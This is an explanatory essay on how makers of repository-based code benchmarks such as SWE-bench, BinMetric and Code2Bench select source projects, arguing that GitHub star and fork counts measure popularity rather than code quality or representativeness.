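# How projects are chosen for realistic code benchmarks, and how well GitHub popularity stands in for quality

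## What is a realistic code benchmark, and why does the choice of projects matter?

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, or the programming tools built on them, under equal conditions. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 291 such benchmarks that had appeared before June 2025 in *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering*. AI companies also use the scores to promote new models, and other companies consult them when choosing coding tools to buy, as Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

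A code benchmark is realistic to the extent that its tasks resemble the programming work its users want to know about. To achieve this, many benchmark makers now take tasks from real open-source projects, whose source code anyone may read, change and share. The meaning of a score then depends a good deal on which projects they choose.

### From puzzles to repositories

Early benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of short exercises. The best known is HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). In one problem, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a one-sentence description, which asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions in a list of whole numbers. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12 (positions count from zero, so 5 and 7 qualify). The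 model writes the rest of the function, and a program then runs it on several inputs and checks the results. These checks are called unit tests, and each problem has 7.7 on average. A problem counts as solved only if the function passes every test, and the score is the share of problems solved. Codex, the model presented in the paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-3, an older general-purpose model, solved none.

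That format had two weaknesses. First, good models now solve nearly all the problems, so the test can no longer rank them. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passes 92.7% of HumanEval. Second, the problems are a few lines long and stand alone, whereas most programming consists of changing a large body of code that other people wrote. Google engineer Satish Chandra, in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* (Communications of the ACM), describes HumanEval as a set of coding puzzles far from any engineer's daily work, except perhaps that of someone preparing for a job interview.

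The obvious place to look for less artificial tasks was GitHub, a website where developers store software and work on it together. Its basic unit is the repository, which holds a project's files and the history of their changes. Each recorded change is a commit. When the developers consider a version ready for use, they can package and publish it as a release. Other users can give a repository a star, which GitHub's glossary defines as a "bookmark or display of appreciation". Many of GitHub's rankings depend on star counts, according to its page *Saving repositories with stars*. A fork is a user's own copy of somebody else's repository, which the user can change without affecting the original.

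On GitHub, an issue is a posted bug report, request or question. A pull request is a proposed change, which the project's maintainers (the people who manage the repository) can discuss, reject or merge into the code. A merged pull request that resolves an issue therefore provides almost everything needed for a benchmark task: a user's description of the problem, the state of the code at the time, a solution the maintainers accepted and, often, new tests to check it.

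*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned that material into a benchmark. One of its tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that generates software documentation. A user had reported that a Sphinx extension misformatted the heading "Other Parameters" whenever a certain setting was on. The model under test, SWE-Llama, received the text of this issue, some instructions and the files that the real fix had changed, 1,558 lines in all. It had to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. SWE-Llama found the right function but rewrote it as though the setting were always on, whereas the human developer's fix checks the setting first.

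Such a task is scored with two groups of tests that the model doesn't see. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed correctly. The second group passes both before and after a correct fix, so it shows whether the patch has broken something that used to work. SWE-Llama's patch failed a test that runs with the setting off, so the task counted as unsolved, and the model got no credit for finding the right place. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes.

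The 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench differ from HumanEval's mainly in the amount of existing code around the answer. The average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests, and the average human fix changes 33 of those lines. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened for OpenAI. By February 2026, the leading score on it was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The original SWE-bench covers only Python, but others have applied its method to more languages. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), for instance, has 1,632 tasks in seven languages.

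Besides being realistic, tasks taken from public repositories need little human labour to collect, and the supply grows as developers close new issues. The drawback is the risk of contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because their models had trained on much of GitHub, which contained solutions to existing exercises. A benchmark built from public repositories lacks the protection that handwritten problems give.

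### Realistic for which software?

Jimenez and colleagues took their tasks from 12 popular Python repositories, reasoning that popular repositories tend to be better maintained, with clearer contributor guidelines and more thorough tests. This may be true, but it doesn't establish which wider group of projects the 12 represent.

Suppose a city wants to know how clean its restaurant kitchens are. The *population* is every restaurant in the city, because the answer should apply to all of them. Inspectors cannot visit them all, so they need a *representative sample*, a selection with the same mix of relevant properties (size, price, age of the building) as the whole city. Drawing enough restaurants at random would come close. Suppose the inspectors instead visit the fifty restaurants with the most online reviews, on the theory that diners favour clean places. They are using the number of reviews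 as a *proxy*, a quantity measured in place of another that is harder to measure. The theory may be wrong, in which case the fifty restaurants are just busy. If it is right, the fifty kitchens are cleaner than average and the report will overstate how clean the city's kitchens are, so a better proxy for quality gives a less accurate picture of the ordinary case.

A benchmark's population is all the software to which its results should apply, and calling the benchmark "realistic" means very little until someone names that population. Student programs, popular open-source libraries and company software are all real code, but they differ widely. Student programs are typically short, have one author and go out of use once the course ends, and a company that sells a tutoring tool would want a benchmark full of them. Popular open-source libraries may have hundreds of contributors and a long public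 record of discussion. For company software, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of tasks from private codebases licensed from businesses. The tasks include billing, tax calculation and moving customers between systems, under rules peculiar to each company. The best model tested resolved 38.8%. The benchmark's ten tasks all come from companies willing to license their code, so they are a thin sample of what companies run.

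Most activity on GitHub takes place in private repositories, which benchmark makers cannot look at without permission. In 2025, 63% of repositories were public, but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones, according to GitHub figures summarised in It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. The share of private contributions is not a measure of commercial software, because students and hobbyists keep private repositories too.

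The population a benchmark samples from also changes over time. In September 2026, more than 40% of GitHub pull requests began as a draft by an AI agent, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A benchmark built from 2020 pull requests may accurately reflect how people programmed then, but not how they program now.

Benchmark makers do not always separate these meanings. Li and colleagues built RealBench to match industry practice, where they argue developers work from a structured design rather than a loose description. Yet its 61 projects are public GitHub repositories with more than ten stars each, a minimum they set to ensure quality. "Real-world" here refers to how they say companies work, not to the source of the code.

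### Projects, tasks and scoring

RealBench shows that a benchmark can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another, so it helps to consider the source project, the task and the scoring separately.

A benchmark can use real projects and still set an unusual task. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, uses 200 real open-source programs, including the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the model gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. Few developers have to do this. The task may still be a good test of long, patient work, but including a famous program like FFmpeg doesn't make it typical. RealBench's tasks are closer to ordinary practice, but its makers produced the design diagrams by running an analysis tool over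 the finished code. A developer in a company would have the design before the code, and it would probably match the finished program less closely.

Scoring can go wrong even when the project and task are both real. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors. The issue is a request for diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a model that solves the problem under any other name fails. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. These were the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the rate for the whole benchmark must be lower.

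Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, as a replacement. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, some because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's explanation is sensible. People wrote these issues and tests for each other, often in the middle of a long conversation, and a test meant to check one particular change is a poor standard for judging every other possible change. Using real issues and tests therefore doesn't guarantee realistic grading. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is an attempt to make grading more realistic. It scores each solution on weighted criteria for whether a maintainer could merge it, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. The top model, Claude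 Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

The choice of project comes first and constrains the other two, so it is the main subject here. Jimenez and colleagues could use only pull requests that changed a project's tests, so a repository without tests could not have supplied any tasks, however typical it was. Engineers can later remove tasks with vague descriptions or bad tests, as they did for SWE-bench Verified, but tasks drawn from popular Python libraries will still not cover other kinds of software, such as payroll systems. Benchmark makers commonly say that they want projects that are realistic, diverse, of good quality, credible and maintained, and they often judge these qualities by counting stars, forks, releases and commits.

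Any conclusion about software in general drawn from a benchmark depends on a chain of inferences. The benchmark's makers choose projects that they treat as representative of some population, then create tasks from them that they treat as representative of the work developers do there. Models attempt the tasks, and tests score the attempts. Readers take the score as a measure of how well each model does that work, and then infer from it how good the model is at programming in general. SWE-bench started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 repositories, filtered them down to 2,294 tasks (roughly one in forty), and summarizes each model's results as a single percentage.

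Simple arithmetic shows how much the last step depends on the first. If a population contains several kinds of software, a model's success rate across all of it is the weighted average

*s* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …,

where *w*₁ is the share of the work that belongs to the first kind, *s*₁ is the model's success rate on that kind, and so on. Take an invented case in which a model succeeds on 80% of tasks in popular libraries and 40% of tasks in company code, and company code makes up four fifths of the work. The true average is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%, or 48%. A benchmark that draws only on popular libraries will report 80%, even if every one of its tasks is authentic and every test is fair.

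## What are the five criteria, and how are they turned into numbers?

*BinMetric* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines all five criteria and attaches a measure to each, so it is a good example of how a word like "quality" becomes a number. The benchmark tests whether language models can make sense of binary code, the instructions that a processor runs. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into binary. Software companies often release only the binary, with the names of functions and variables removed. A security analyst who suspects that such a program is malware has to work out what it does from the instructions alone, which is called reverse engineering.

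Shang and colleagues made their questions by putting open-source projects through the same process. They compiled each project, stripped the names and ran the result through IDA Pro, a standard reverse-engineering tool that produces assembly code (a readable listing of the machine instructions) and pseudo-code (a rough reconstruction of the program in a C-like form). In one kind of question, the model reads the assembly code of a single function and must write C source code for it. The project's own source code is the answer key, so the projects had to be open source, even though analysts mostly use these skills on software whose source they cannot see.

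### Definitions and measures

The criteria apply to the projects that supply the code. Here is each definition beside its measure and the result that Shang and colleagues report:

| Criterion | Definition | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realisticity | Code from complete real-world projects written by developers, not toy programs, fragments or synthetic code | Whether the code comes from real-world projects | Yes, 20 projects |
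| Diversity | Code from various fields and application domains, to avoid bias and test models in different contexts | Number of domains | 11 |
| Quality | Clear structure, logical organisation, good naming | Average GitHub stars and forks | 18,480 stars, 3,900 forks |
| Credibility | Code from projects that reputable developers or organisations maintain | Whether a reputable organisation maintains the project | No separate result |
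| Maintenance | Code from regularly updated, actively maintained and well-documented projects that reflect current practice | Average releases and commits | 75.8 releases, 15,500 commits |

On credibility, the authors say only that they chose "high-star" projects, "ensuring excellent code quality, credibility, and maintenance".

BinMetric also cites three standards as informing its criteria: guidance on trustworthy AI from NIST, the US standards institute; ISO/IEC 25010:2011, an international model of software quality; and IEEE 730-2014, a standard for quality assurance in software projects. It doesn't say which criterion came from which standard. The standards may have inspired the definitions, but they don't support the measures. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, such as safety, privacy, transparency and fairness. These describe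 a finished AI system and don't help in choosing C projects. ISO/IEC 25010 is closer, because it includes maintainability, roughly how easily developers can understand, change and test a program, which resembles BinMetric's definition of quality. But the ISO model doesn't suggest measuring maintainability by popularity. IEEE 730 covers how a team plans and carries out its checks, which the number of releases or commits doesn't show.

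The vocabulary probably comes more directly from *GenderCARE* (2024), a framework for measuring gender bias in language models that shares two authors with BinMetric. *GenderCARE* also cites NIST as an inspiration, and its six criteria for a good benchmark already included "realisticity" and "diversity". In *GenderCARE*, realisticity requires that the data come from real-world scenarios and that the benchmark be able to judge open-ended answers like those in a natural conversation. BinMetric's version covers only the origin of the data, so a benchmark with a wholly artificial task could satisfy it, though Shang and colleagues argue separately that their tasks mirror the work of reverse engineers.

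Still, writing the criteria down is useful. Shang and colleagues name all 20 projects, so anyone can look one up and dispute whether it belongs. Many benchmark makers give readers much less to check. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. It found no description of any data quality check for 46% of them, and 14.7% were not open source, in some cases because the links had died. Of 30 benchmarks it studied more closely, 23.3% did not specify their intended application. Shang and colleagues spent about 60 hours annotating and checking BinMetric's questions by hand, and they also searched for leaked data.

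### What the numbers measure

The 20 projects include some of the most widely used C software. Nine of the eleven domains have two projects each:

- **Audio:** audio and miniaudio
- **Compression:** 7z and zstd
- **Cryptography:** OpenSSL and libsodium
- **Databases:** Redis and SQLite
- **Data formats:** Libexpat and Ultrajson
- **Deep learning:** Llama2.c and Whisper.cpp
- **Images:** Libvips and ImageMagick
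- **Networking:** Curl and Masscan
- **Web:** Mongoose and libhv

FFmpeg is the only video project, and C-Algorithms the only one in the "algorithm" domain.

Of the five criteria, quality has the measure that least matches its definition. Structure, organisation and naming are all visible in the code, so a program can check whether names follow a convention or functions are too long, and an experienced programmer can judge whether a sample is well organised. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the code that accompanies safety benchmarks, includes a questionnaire on how to check such code. Its main options are static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it), manual review, or both. Both methods examine the code itself, whereas stars and forks record what GitHub users did with a repository, and somebody can star a useful program without opening a source file. BinMetric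 offers no evidence on whether popular projects tend to have better code.

*G-Issue* (2026), a study of how issues develop over a project's life, interprets the same counts more cautiously. It selected repositories with at least 3,000 stars, 500 forks, 5,000 commits and 100 active contributors. It takes many stars and forks as a sign of popularity and many commits as a sign of maintenance, but makes no claim about how well the code is written.

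Shang and colleagues' choice of measure has support in a 55-item checklist for benchmark makers by Cao and colleagues. One item recommends considering the quality of the data source, and gives stars, forks, downloads and the date of the last update as examples of what to check. But the checklist has a separate item on whether the source is representative, and two more on sample size and sampling method. BinMetric has no criterion for any of these, unless diversity counts. This may be a common oversight, since more than 15% of the 49 researchers whom Cao and colleagues surveyed were unaware that the data must be representative of what the benchmark is meant to evaluate.

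The argument is also circular. Shang and colleagues picked projects with many stars, then gave the average number of stars as their measure of quality. Any set of projects picked this way will have a high average, even if stars have nothing to do with quality, so the figure of 18,480 confirms only that they followed their own selection rule. To learn anything about quality, they would need a measure that played no part in the selection, such as ratings from programmers who read samples of the code without knowing which project they came from.

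The averages may be meant only to describe the chosen projects, which they do accurately. In that case, the row in the table should be labeled "popularity".

Even as a description, an average leaves out how much the projects differ. Take an invented set in which nineteen projects have 5,000 stars each and one has 275,000. The average is

(19 × 5,000 + 275,000) / 20 = 18,500,

almost exactly BinMetric's figure, although nineteen of the twenty projects have little more than a quarter of that number. Shang and colleagues do not list stars for individual projects, so a reader cannot tell from the paper whether their set looks like this or has 20 projects with about 18,000 stars each. The median would help, since in the invented set it is 5,000. A minimum would help more, because it applies to every project. *Code2Bench* (2025), for instance, admits only repositories with at least 500 stars and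 at least one commit in the three months before its cutoff for collecting data, and its makers publish the full list of sources. A minimum number of stars is still a measure of popularity, but at least the reader knows that no project fell below it.

BinMetric's averages can obscure large differences between projects. C-Algorithms, for example, is a GitHub repository with 22,100 stars and no releases, according to releasealert.dev's *TheAlgorithms/C*. Its star count is above BinMetric's average (though the two figures may come from different dates), so by BinMetric's measure it is one of the better projects in the set. Its lack of releases isn't visible in the average of 75.8, which the set reaches if the other nineteen projects average 79.8. In an undated copy of TheAlgorithms' GitHub page, the newest change dates from September 2023. This doesn't make it a bad project, since a collection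 of algorithms has little reason to publish releases and may not need frequent changes. But the definition requires projects to be "regularly updated", and the averages don't show whether this one is.

Another weakness of the maintenance measure is that it counts releases and commits over a project's lifetime, so it doesn't show whether the project is still active. A project that made 15,000 commits by 2015 and then stopped has the same total as one that has made 1,500 a year for the past ten years, but only the second fits the definition. The definition also includes documentation, which neither total measures. Shang and colleagues found some direct evidence about documentation while making their questions. They had hoped to use programmers' comments as model summaries of what each function does, but fewer than 20% of the functions had comments, and many of those comments did not describe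 the function's purpose. This doesn't prove that the documentation was poor, since a project can have an excellent manual and few comments in its code, but it is better evidence about documentation than the number of commits.

The measure for credibility mostly repeats the definition. Shang and colleagues give no rule for deciding who is reputable, so two people could disagree about the same project. The measure is also narrower than the definition, which includes reputable developers as well as organisations. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, wrote Llama2.c, a small program for running language models. It meets the definition but fails a literal reading of the measure. Star and fork counts are also harder to interpret for projects such as SQLite, which keep only a copy of their code on GitHub.

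### From 20 projects to 1,000 questions

Good projects improve a benchmark only if its questions actually come from them. Shang and colleagues describe BinMetric as 1,000 questions derived from 20 real-world projects, but the details of how they made the questions are more complicated:

| Task for the model | Questions | Where the material comes from | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
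| Decompilation: write source code for a function | 250 | Random sample from the projects | Original source code |
| Signature recovery: give a function's name, inputs and type of output | 250 | Random sample from the projects | Original source code |
| Summarisation: describe what a function does | 250 | Selection from the projects | ChatGPT's drafts, which people checked |
| Assembly generation: write assembly code from a description | 100 | Instructions by the authors | Test cases by the authors |
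| Algorithm classification: name the type of algorithm | 80 | C-Algorithms only | Labels by the authors |
| Call-site reconstruction: recover a call to another function | 70 | Sample from the projects | Manual annotation |

The 100 assembly-generation questions do not use code from the 20 projects, so the care taken in choosing those projects does not affect them. One question asks for a program that reads a list of numbers and sorts it by bubble sort, a simple method that beginners learn. It is closer to a HumanEval puzzle than to anything in OpenSSL.

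All 80 algorithm-classification questions come from C-Algorithms. The model reads a function in pseudo-code and picks a category from a list that includes sorting, searching and ciphers. The repository's description in ecosyste.ms' *TheAlgorithms/C* says that it implements algorithms "in C for educational purposes", and its tags include "learn-to-code" and "interview-questions". The code meets the realisticity criterion in the sense that people wrote it and the repository exists. But the definition rules out toy programs, and a collection of worked examples is at best a borderline case, which a yes-or-no measure cannot record. The choice may have been a practical compromise, since a textbook algorithm has one clear label, while a function in FFmpeg may do several things at once. That makes the answers easier to mark, but probably also makes the questions easier than the real task.

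Researchers can also reasonably drop realisticity in this sense. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), which shares several authors with BinMetric, is a benchmark for undoing obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of a program to make it hard to understand. It uses single files from CodeNet, a large collection of solutions to programming problems, rather than whole projects. The paper's stated reasons for trusting CodeNet are that professionals curated it and researchers widely recognise it. Much of that code would probably count as toy programs by BinMetric's definition.

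The reference answers to the summarisation questions, a quarter of the answer key, began as ChatGPT's descriptions of project code, which Shang and colleagues then checked by hand. The scoring rewards overlap in wording, so a model that phrases things as ChatGPT does could score higher than one that is equally correct. There is no obvious sign that this happened. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the ChatGPT model in the experiments, scored below several open models on this task.

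That leaves 570 questions, 57% of the total, in which both the code and the answer come from the projects.

The same problem of counting arises with diversity. Eleven domains means that at least one project from each of eleven domains went into the pool. It does not show how many questions came out. Shang and colleagues give the number of questions for each task, but not for each project or domain, so nobody can check the balance from the paper. For decompilation and signature recovery they sampled at random. If every function had the same chance of selection, large projects would supply most of the questions. The expected number of questions from a domain would be

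250 × *n* / *N*,

where *n* is the number of functions in that domain and *N* the number in the whole pool. In an invented pool of 100,000 functions, a domain with only 200 of them would supply half a question on average, and there is about a 61% chance that it would supply none at all. The benchmark's makers could still report eleven domains.

A better figure would take account of each domain's share of the questions. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they count species, and one of their solutions is the effective number

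*D* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²),

where *p*₁ is the share of the first domain, and so on for all *k* domains. If eleven domains have equal shares, *D* is 11. If one domain supplies 60% of the questions and each of the other ten supplies 4%, *D* is about 2.7, so the benchmark is hardly more varied than one with three equal domains. Shang and colleagues could calculate this easily, because they recorded the project name with each piece of code.

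Vergopoulos, Mueller and Vechev found this kind of imbalance in SWE-bench, where more than half of the tasks come from just two of the 12 repositories (*Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, 2025). BinMetric may be more or less balanced than SWE-bench.

A count of domains also doesn't show which ones are missing. Shang and colleagues introduce their benchmark by pointing to malware and firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras, but neither is among the eleven domains. They also compiled everything for x86-64, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers, although they cite the variety of processors in connected devices as a reason for binary analysis.

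The effect of a narrow source can be large even when it supplies few questions. BinMetric's overall score is the plain average of the six task scores (calculating it this way reproduces the averages that Shang and colleagues report for open and closed models). The 80 algorithm questions are 8% of the benchmark, but they determine a sixth of the overall score. They matter even more for the ranking, because models differ far more on this task than on most of the others: scores range from 15% to 83.75%, compared with 16.6% to 26% for decompilation. Leaving out tasks and averaging the remaining published scores gives a different winner each time:

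| Tasks in the average | Best model | GPT-4's score and place |
|---|---|---|
| All six | GPT-4, 30.2 | 30.2, first |
| Without algorithm classification | CodeLlama-34B, 22.0 | 19.5, fourth |
| Without algorithm classification or assembly generation | WizardCoder-33B, 23.5 | 21.8, second |

GPT-4's first place in BinMetric depended on 80 questions from one teaching repository. If it had answered five more of them wrong, CodeLlama-34B would have been ahead. The averages combine very different kinds of score, so small gaps mean little, and the models are now too out of date for anyone to choose between them on this basis.

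## How do benchmark makers choose their projects in practice?

Shang and colleagues don't say how many stars a project needed to count as "high-star" for BinMetric, or which list they chose from. They may have set a minimum number of stars, or they may have started with the most popular C projects and worked down, and these two methods can produce very different sets of projects.

A *popularity threshold* sets a minimum, and the benchmark's makers choose among the projects above it by some other means, such as a random draw. A *popularity ranking* takes the projects with the most stars until there are enough. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (2026), a study of the files that repositories contain, used a threshold. It found 116,013 repositories, excluding forks, with at least 100 stars, at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026. It then drew the 10,000 it needed at random, to avoid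 getting only the most popular. Half of the repositories drawn have 211 stars or fewer. Taking the 10,000 with the most stars would have kept only the top 8.6% of the pool and excluded any project with 211 stars.

Rankings are also hard to reproduce. *The Fault in Our Stars* (Maj, Muroya and colleagues, 2024) mentions a research team that saw close to 3,000 projects pass through the top 1,000 in two months. A project can drop out of a ranking because others have gained stars, but whether it meets a star threshold depends only on its own count.

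### Eight sets of rules

Benchmark makers use both procedures, and some rely on their own judgement instead. Five benchmarks besides SWE-bench, Multi-SWE-bench and Code2Bench show the range. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, automated SWE-bench's method so they could add new issues every month. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, looked for longer tasks like those companies face. *AInsteinBench* (2025) tests models on scientific software. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UCRBench*, ask models to read a program and list its use cases, which are what people can do with it, such as creating an account. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built CRBugBench, which tests whether a model reviewing a proposed change notices a bug that human developers confirmed.

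| Benchmark | Source list | Popularity rule | Activity rule | Domain rule | Other filters | Projects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Python packages on PyPI | Top 100 by downloads | None stated | None stated | Open licence; fixes that change tests | 12 |
| UCRBench | GitHub, Java | Inspection in order of stars | None stated | Variety of domains | README, functional documentation, modular structure | 9 of 200 inspected |
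| CRBugBench | GitHub, five languages | Top 1,000 by stars | Over 2,000 pull requests; activity within a year | One project per domain and language | Over 200 contributors; no tutorials | 98, plus two private |
| SWE-bench-Live | GitHub, Python | Over 1,000 stars and 200 forks | Over 200 issues and pull requests | None | Open licence; runnable tests | 93 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | GitHub, seven languages | Over 500 stars, with a preference for projects that Google searches recommend | Six months of active maintenance | None stated | Automated testing; latest version must build | 39 |
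| Code2Bench | GitHub, Python and Java | At least 500 stars | Commit within three months | Random draw within ten domains | Test suite; permissive licence; no homework or tutorials | 409 |
| AInsteinBench | Scientific software | Standard tool in its field (no number) | Active discussion and regular releases | Variety of sciences | Repeatable build and unit tests | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GitHub and start-ups | "Substantial user bases" (no number) | Active maintenance | Variety of business, consumer and developer software | Copyleft licence for public code; at most 100 tasks per project | 41 |

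SWE-bench drew its projects from the most downloaded Python packages, without using GitHub stars. Jimenez and colleagues took the top 100 packages on PyPI, the main Python package site, by downloads in August 2023, then found the matching GitHub repositories and checked their licences. Downloads are still a measure of popularity, though each one is at least a sign that a person or program fetched the software. Their account of the selection doesn't explain how they narrowed the 100 packages to 12 repositories.

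Xiao and colleagues ranked GitHub repositories by stars and went down the list, reviewing 200 Java projects and keeping nine. Because they rejected 95% of the projects, the selection depended mostly on conditions other than stars. A project needed a clear README (the introductory page of a repository) and either functional documentation or diagrams of its use cases, because these helped the researchers write the answer key. This rule is practical, but it excludes projects that lack such documents, where a tool that recovers use cases from code would be most useful. A high place in the ranking also didn't guarantee a large system. The smallest of the nine, a library-management program, has 863 lines of code, and the largest has 66,609.

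CRBugBench also starts from a ranking, but Yang and colleagues then spread their choices across domains. They had a language model label each project's domain, checked by hand that the labels were reasonable, and sampled one project per domain in each language. This gave 106 projects in 31 domains. The quota keeps databases, for example, from crowding out games, but every project is still among the 1,000 most starred and has over 200 contributors. These rules fit their stated aim of choosing established, actively maintained projects, but the results may not extend to programs with only a few maintainers.

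*Code2Bench*, by contrast, uses its threshold of 500 stars only to decide which projects are eligible for sampling. Its makers say that the threshold "filters out personal experiments" and ensures a baseline of community scrutiny. They removed homework and tutorials by searching project descriptions for words such as "assignment", "course" and "leetcode" (a site for practising interview questions). This kind of filter targets the sort of repository that supplied BinMetric's 80 algorithm questions. The makers then divided the remaining projects into ten domains and sampled at random within each (stratified sampling). This method ensures that small domains are included, but the results reflect the pool's mix only if each domain's share of the sample equals its share of the pool, or if someone reweights the results afterwards.

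*Multi-SWE-bench* required repositories to have more than 500 stars, then gave priority to those that often came up in Google searches for words such as "high-quality" and "popular". Nobody else could repeat the search step exactly. The paper calls the result "representative of real-world, production-level codebases", but no step in the selection compares the 39 projects with a wider group of production code.

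The makers of scientific and business benchmarks rely more on judgement. *AInsteinBench* chose six projects that had become standard tools in their fields, which its makers associate with a large user base, community discussion and long-term citations. Citations are a suitable measure for scientific software because scientists often cite the software they use. The six projects include RDKit, for chemical data, and the Einstein Toolkit, for simulating black holes and similar objects. The criteria have no cut-offs, so another team could apply them carefully and choose a different set. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark of business software that customers use over the internet, kept one project for each of 30 categories, based on whether it was typical, maintained and possible to build. Its makers also published the candidates they had considered for each category, which makes their choices easier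 to question.

Deng and colleagues chose their public projects largely by licence. They took only code under copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They reason that this creates a legal barrier to commercial training, so models are less likely to have been trained on the code. This gives AI companies a reason to avoid the code but doesn't establish that they did. Code2Bench's makers accepted only permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions, because they wanted to modify and redistribute the code. They dealt with contamination by using only recent commits. Both licence rules exclude a large part of GitHub for reasons unrelated to how typical a project is.

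Deng and colleagues also bought private code from start-ups, which supplied 18 of their 41 projects. They capped each project at 100 tasks. Multi-SWE-bench has no such cap, and GitHub's own command-line tool supplies 397 of its 1,632 tasks, while two other projects supply one each.

### How common is selection by stars?

The best counts come from studies of software, which draw projects from GitHub much as benchmark makers do. Maj and colleagues went through three years (2019 to 2021) of the Mining Software Repositories conference, a meeting for research that uses data from code repositories. They found 41 papers that relied on some part of GitHub:

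| How the researchers chose projects | Papers |
|---|---|
| By stars | 21 |
| By other filters | 10 |
| At random, after filtering | 5 |
| Unknown or proprietary | 5 |

An earlier review by Baltes and Ralph covered 120 software engineering papers. According to Maj and colleagues, it found wide use of convenience sampling, which means studying whatever is easily available. Baltes and Ralph attributed this to the lack of a good sampling frame, a list of the whole population from which to draw a sample.

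In *Effective Construction of Feature Database of Fingerprinting Functions for Code-Clone SCA*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 papers that named the metrics they used to select repositories. They sorted the metrics into popularity (such as stars and forks), activity (such as contributors and length of active life) and user concerns (such as issues and pull requests). Their table lists 20 papers under stars, 14 under issues, eight each under commits, contributors and pull requests, and seven under forks. The 69% share for stars is probably too high for the whole field, because the review left out papers that mention no selection metric. The review has no category for code quality, and it classes stars and forks, which BinMetric uses as a proxy for quality, as measures of popularity.

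Zhu and colleagues were building a database for detecting copied C code. Popularity was closely related to their purpose, because people are more likely to copy from projects they have heard of. Even so, they set their first filter at one star and one fork, and then searched for useful repositories that it had missed. Earlier tools had saved work by using only about 12,000 repositories with at least 100 stars, but this left out relevant code. The new database, drawn from about 193,000 repositories, improved recall (the share of copied code that a tool finds) by 22.65%.

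### Why makers use stars

Convenience explains much of how benchmark makers choose projects. GitHub lets researchers search by stars but, as Maj and colleagues point out, not by *intrinsic attributes* (properties of the code itself). For example, *SIEVE* (2026), a tool that assembles collections of repositories for research, queries GitHub by language, range of creation dates and minimum number of stars. GitHub's search can't apply the tool's minimum number of contributors, so the tool has to check that for each candidate afterwards.

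Stars also help researchers get around a limit in GitHub's search, which returns at most 1,000 repositories per query. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) looked for software that uses this protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other programs. One search term matched 76,249 repositories. To collect them all, the researchers split the search by number of stars and then by creation date. For repositories with no stars, it took 14 rounds of splitting before the first query fell below the limit. Researchers who instead sort by stars and stop at the first 1,000 results get only the most-starred repositories, even if they didn't intend to select by popularity.

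Requiring a minimum number of stars is also an easy way to remove GitHub's many toy projects, and the minimum needn't be high. The Model Context Protocol researchers kept a repository if it had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits. Requiring all three would have left only 3,703 repositories and excluded active projects that one person maintains.

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, give a different reason, the cost of computing. They collected tasks mainly for training models, and an AI agent had to work out how to install and test every project. For common languages they required 25 stars and 15 closed issues. This kept about 20% of the repositories but about 80% of the tasks, so the agent had a fifth as many projects to set up. By these figures, a repository above the line has on average 16 times as many tasks as one below it:

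(80 / 20) / (20 / 80) = 16.

For rarer languages, the minimum drops to ten stars and one closed issue, because the stricter rule would have removed most of an already small pool. This justification is clear and sensible, and it doesn't involve code quality. But the filter removes four fifths of the repositories, mostly those with few tasks to offer, before anyone has tried to run them.

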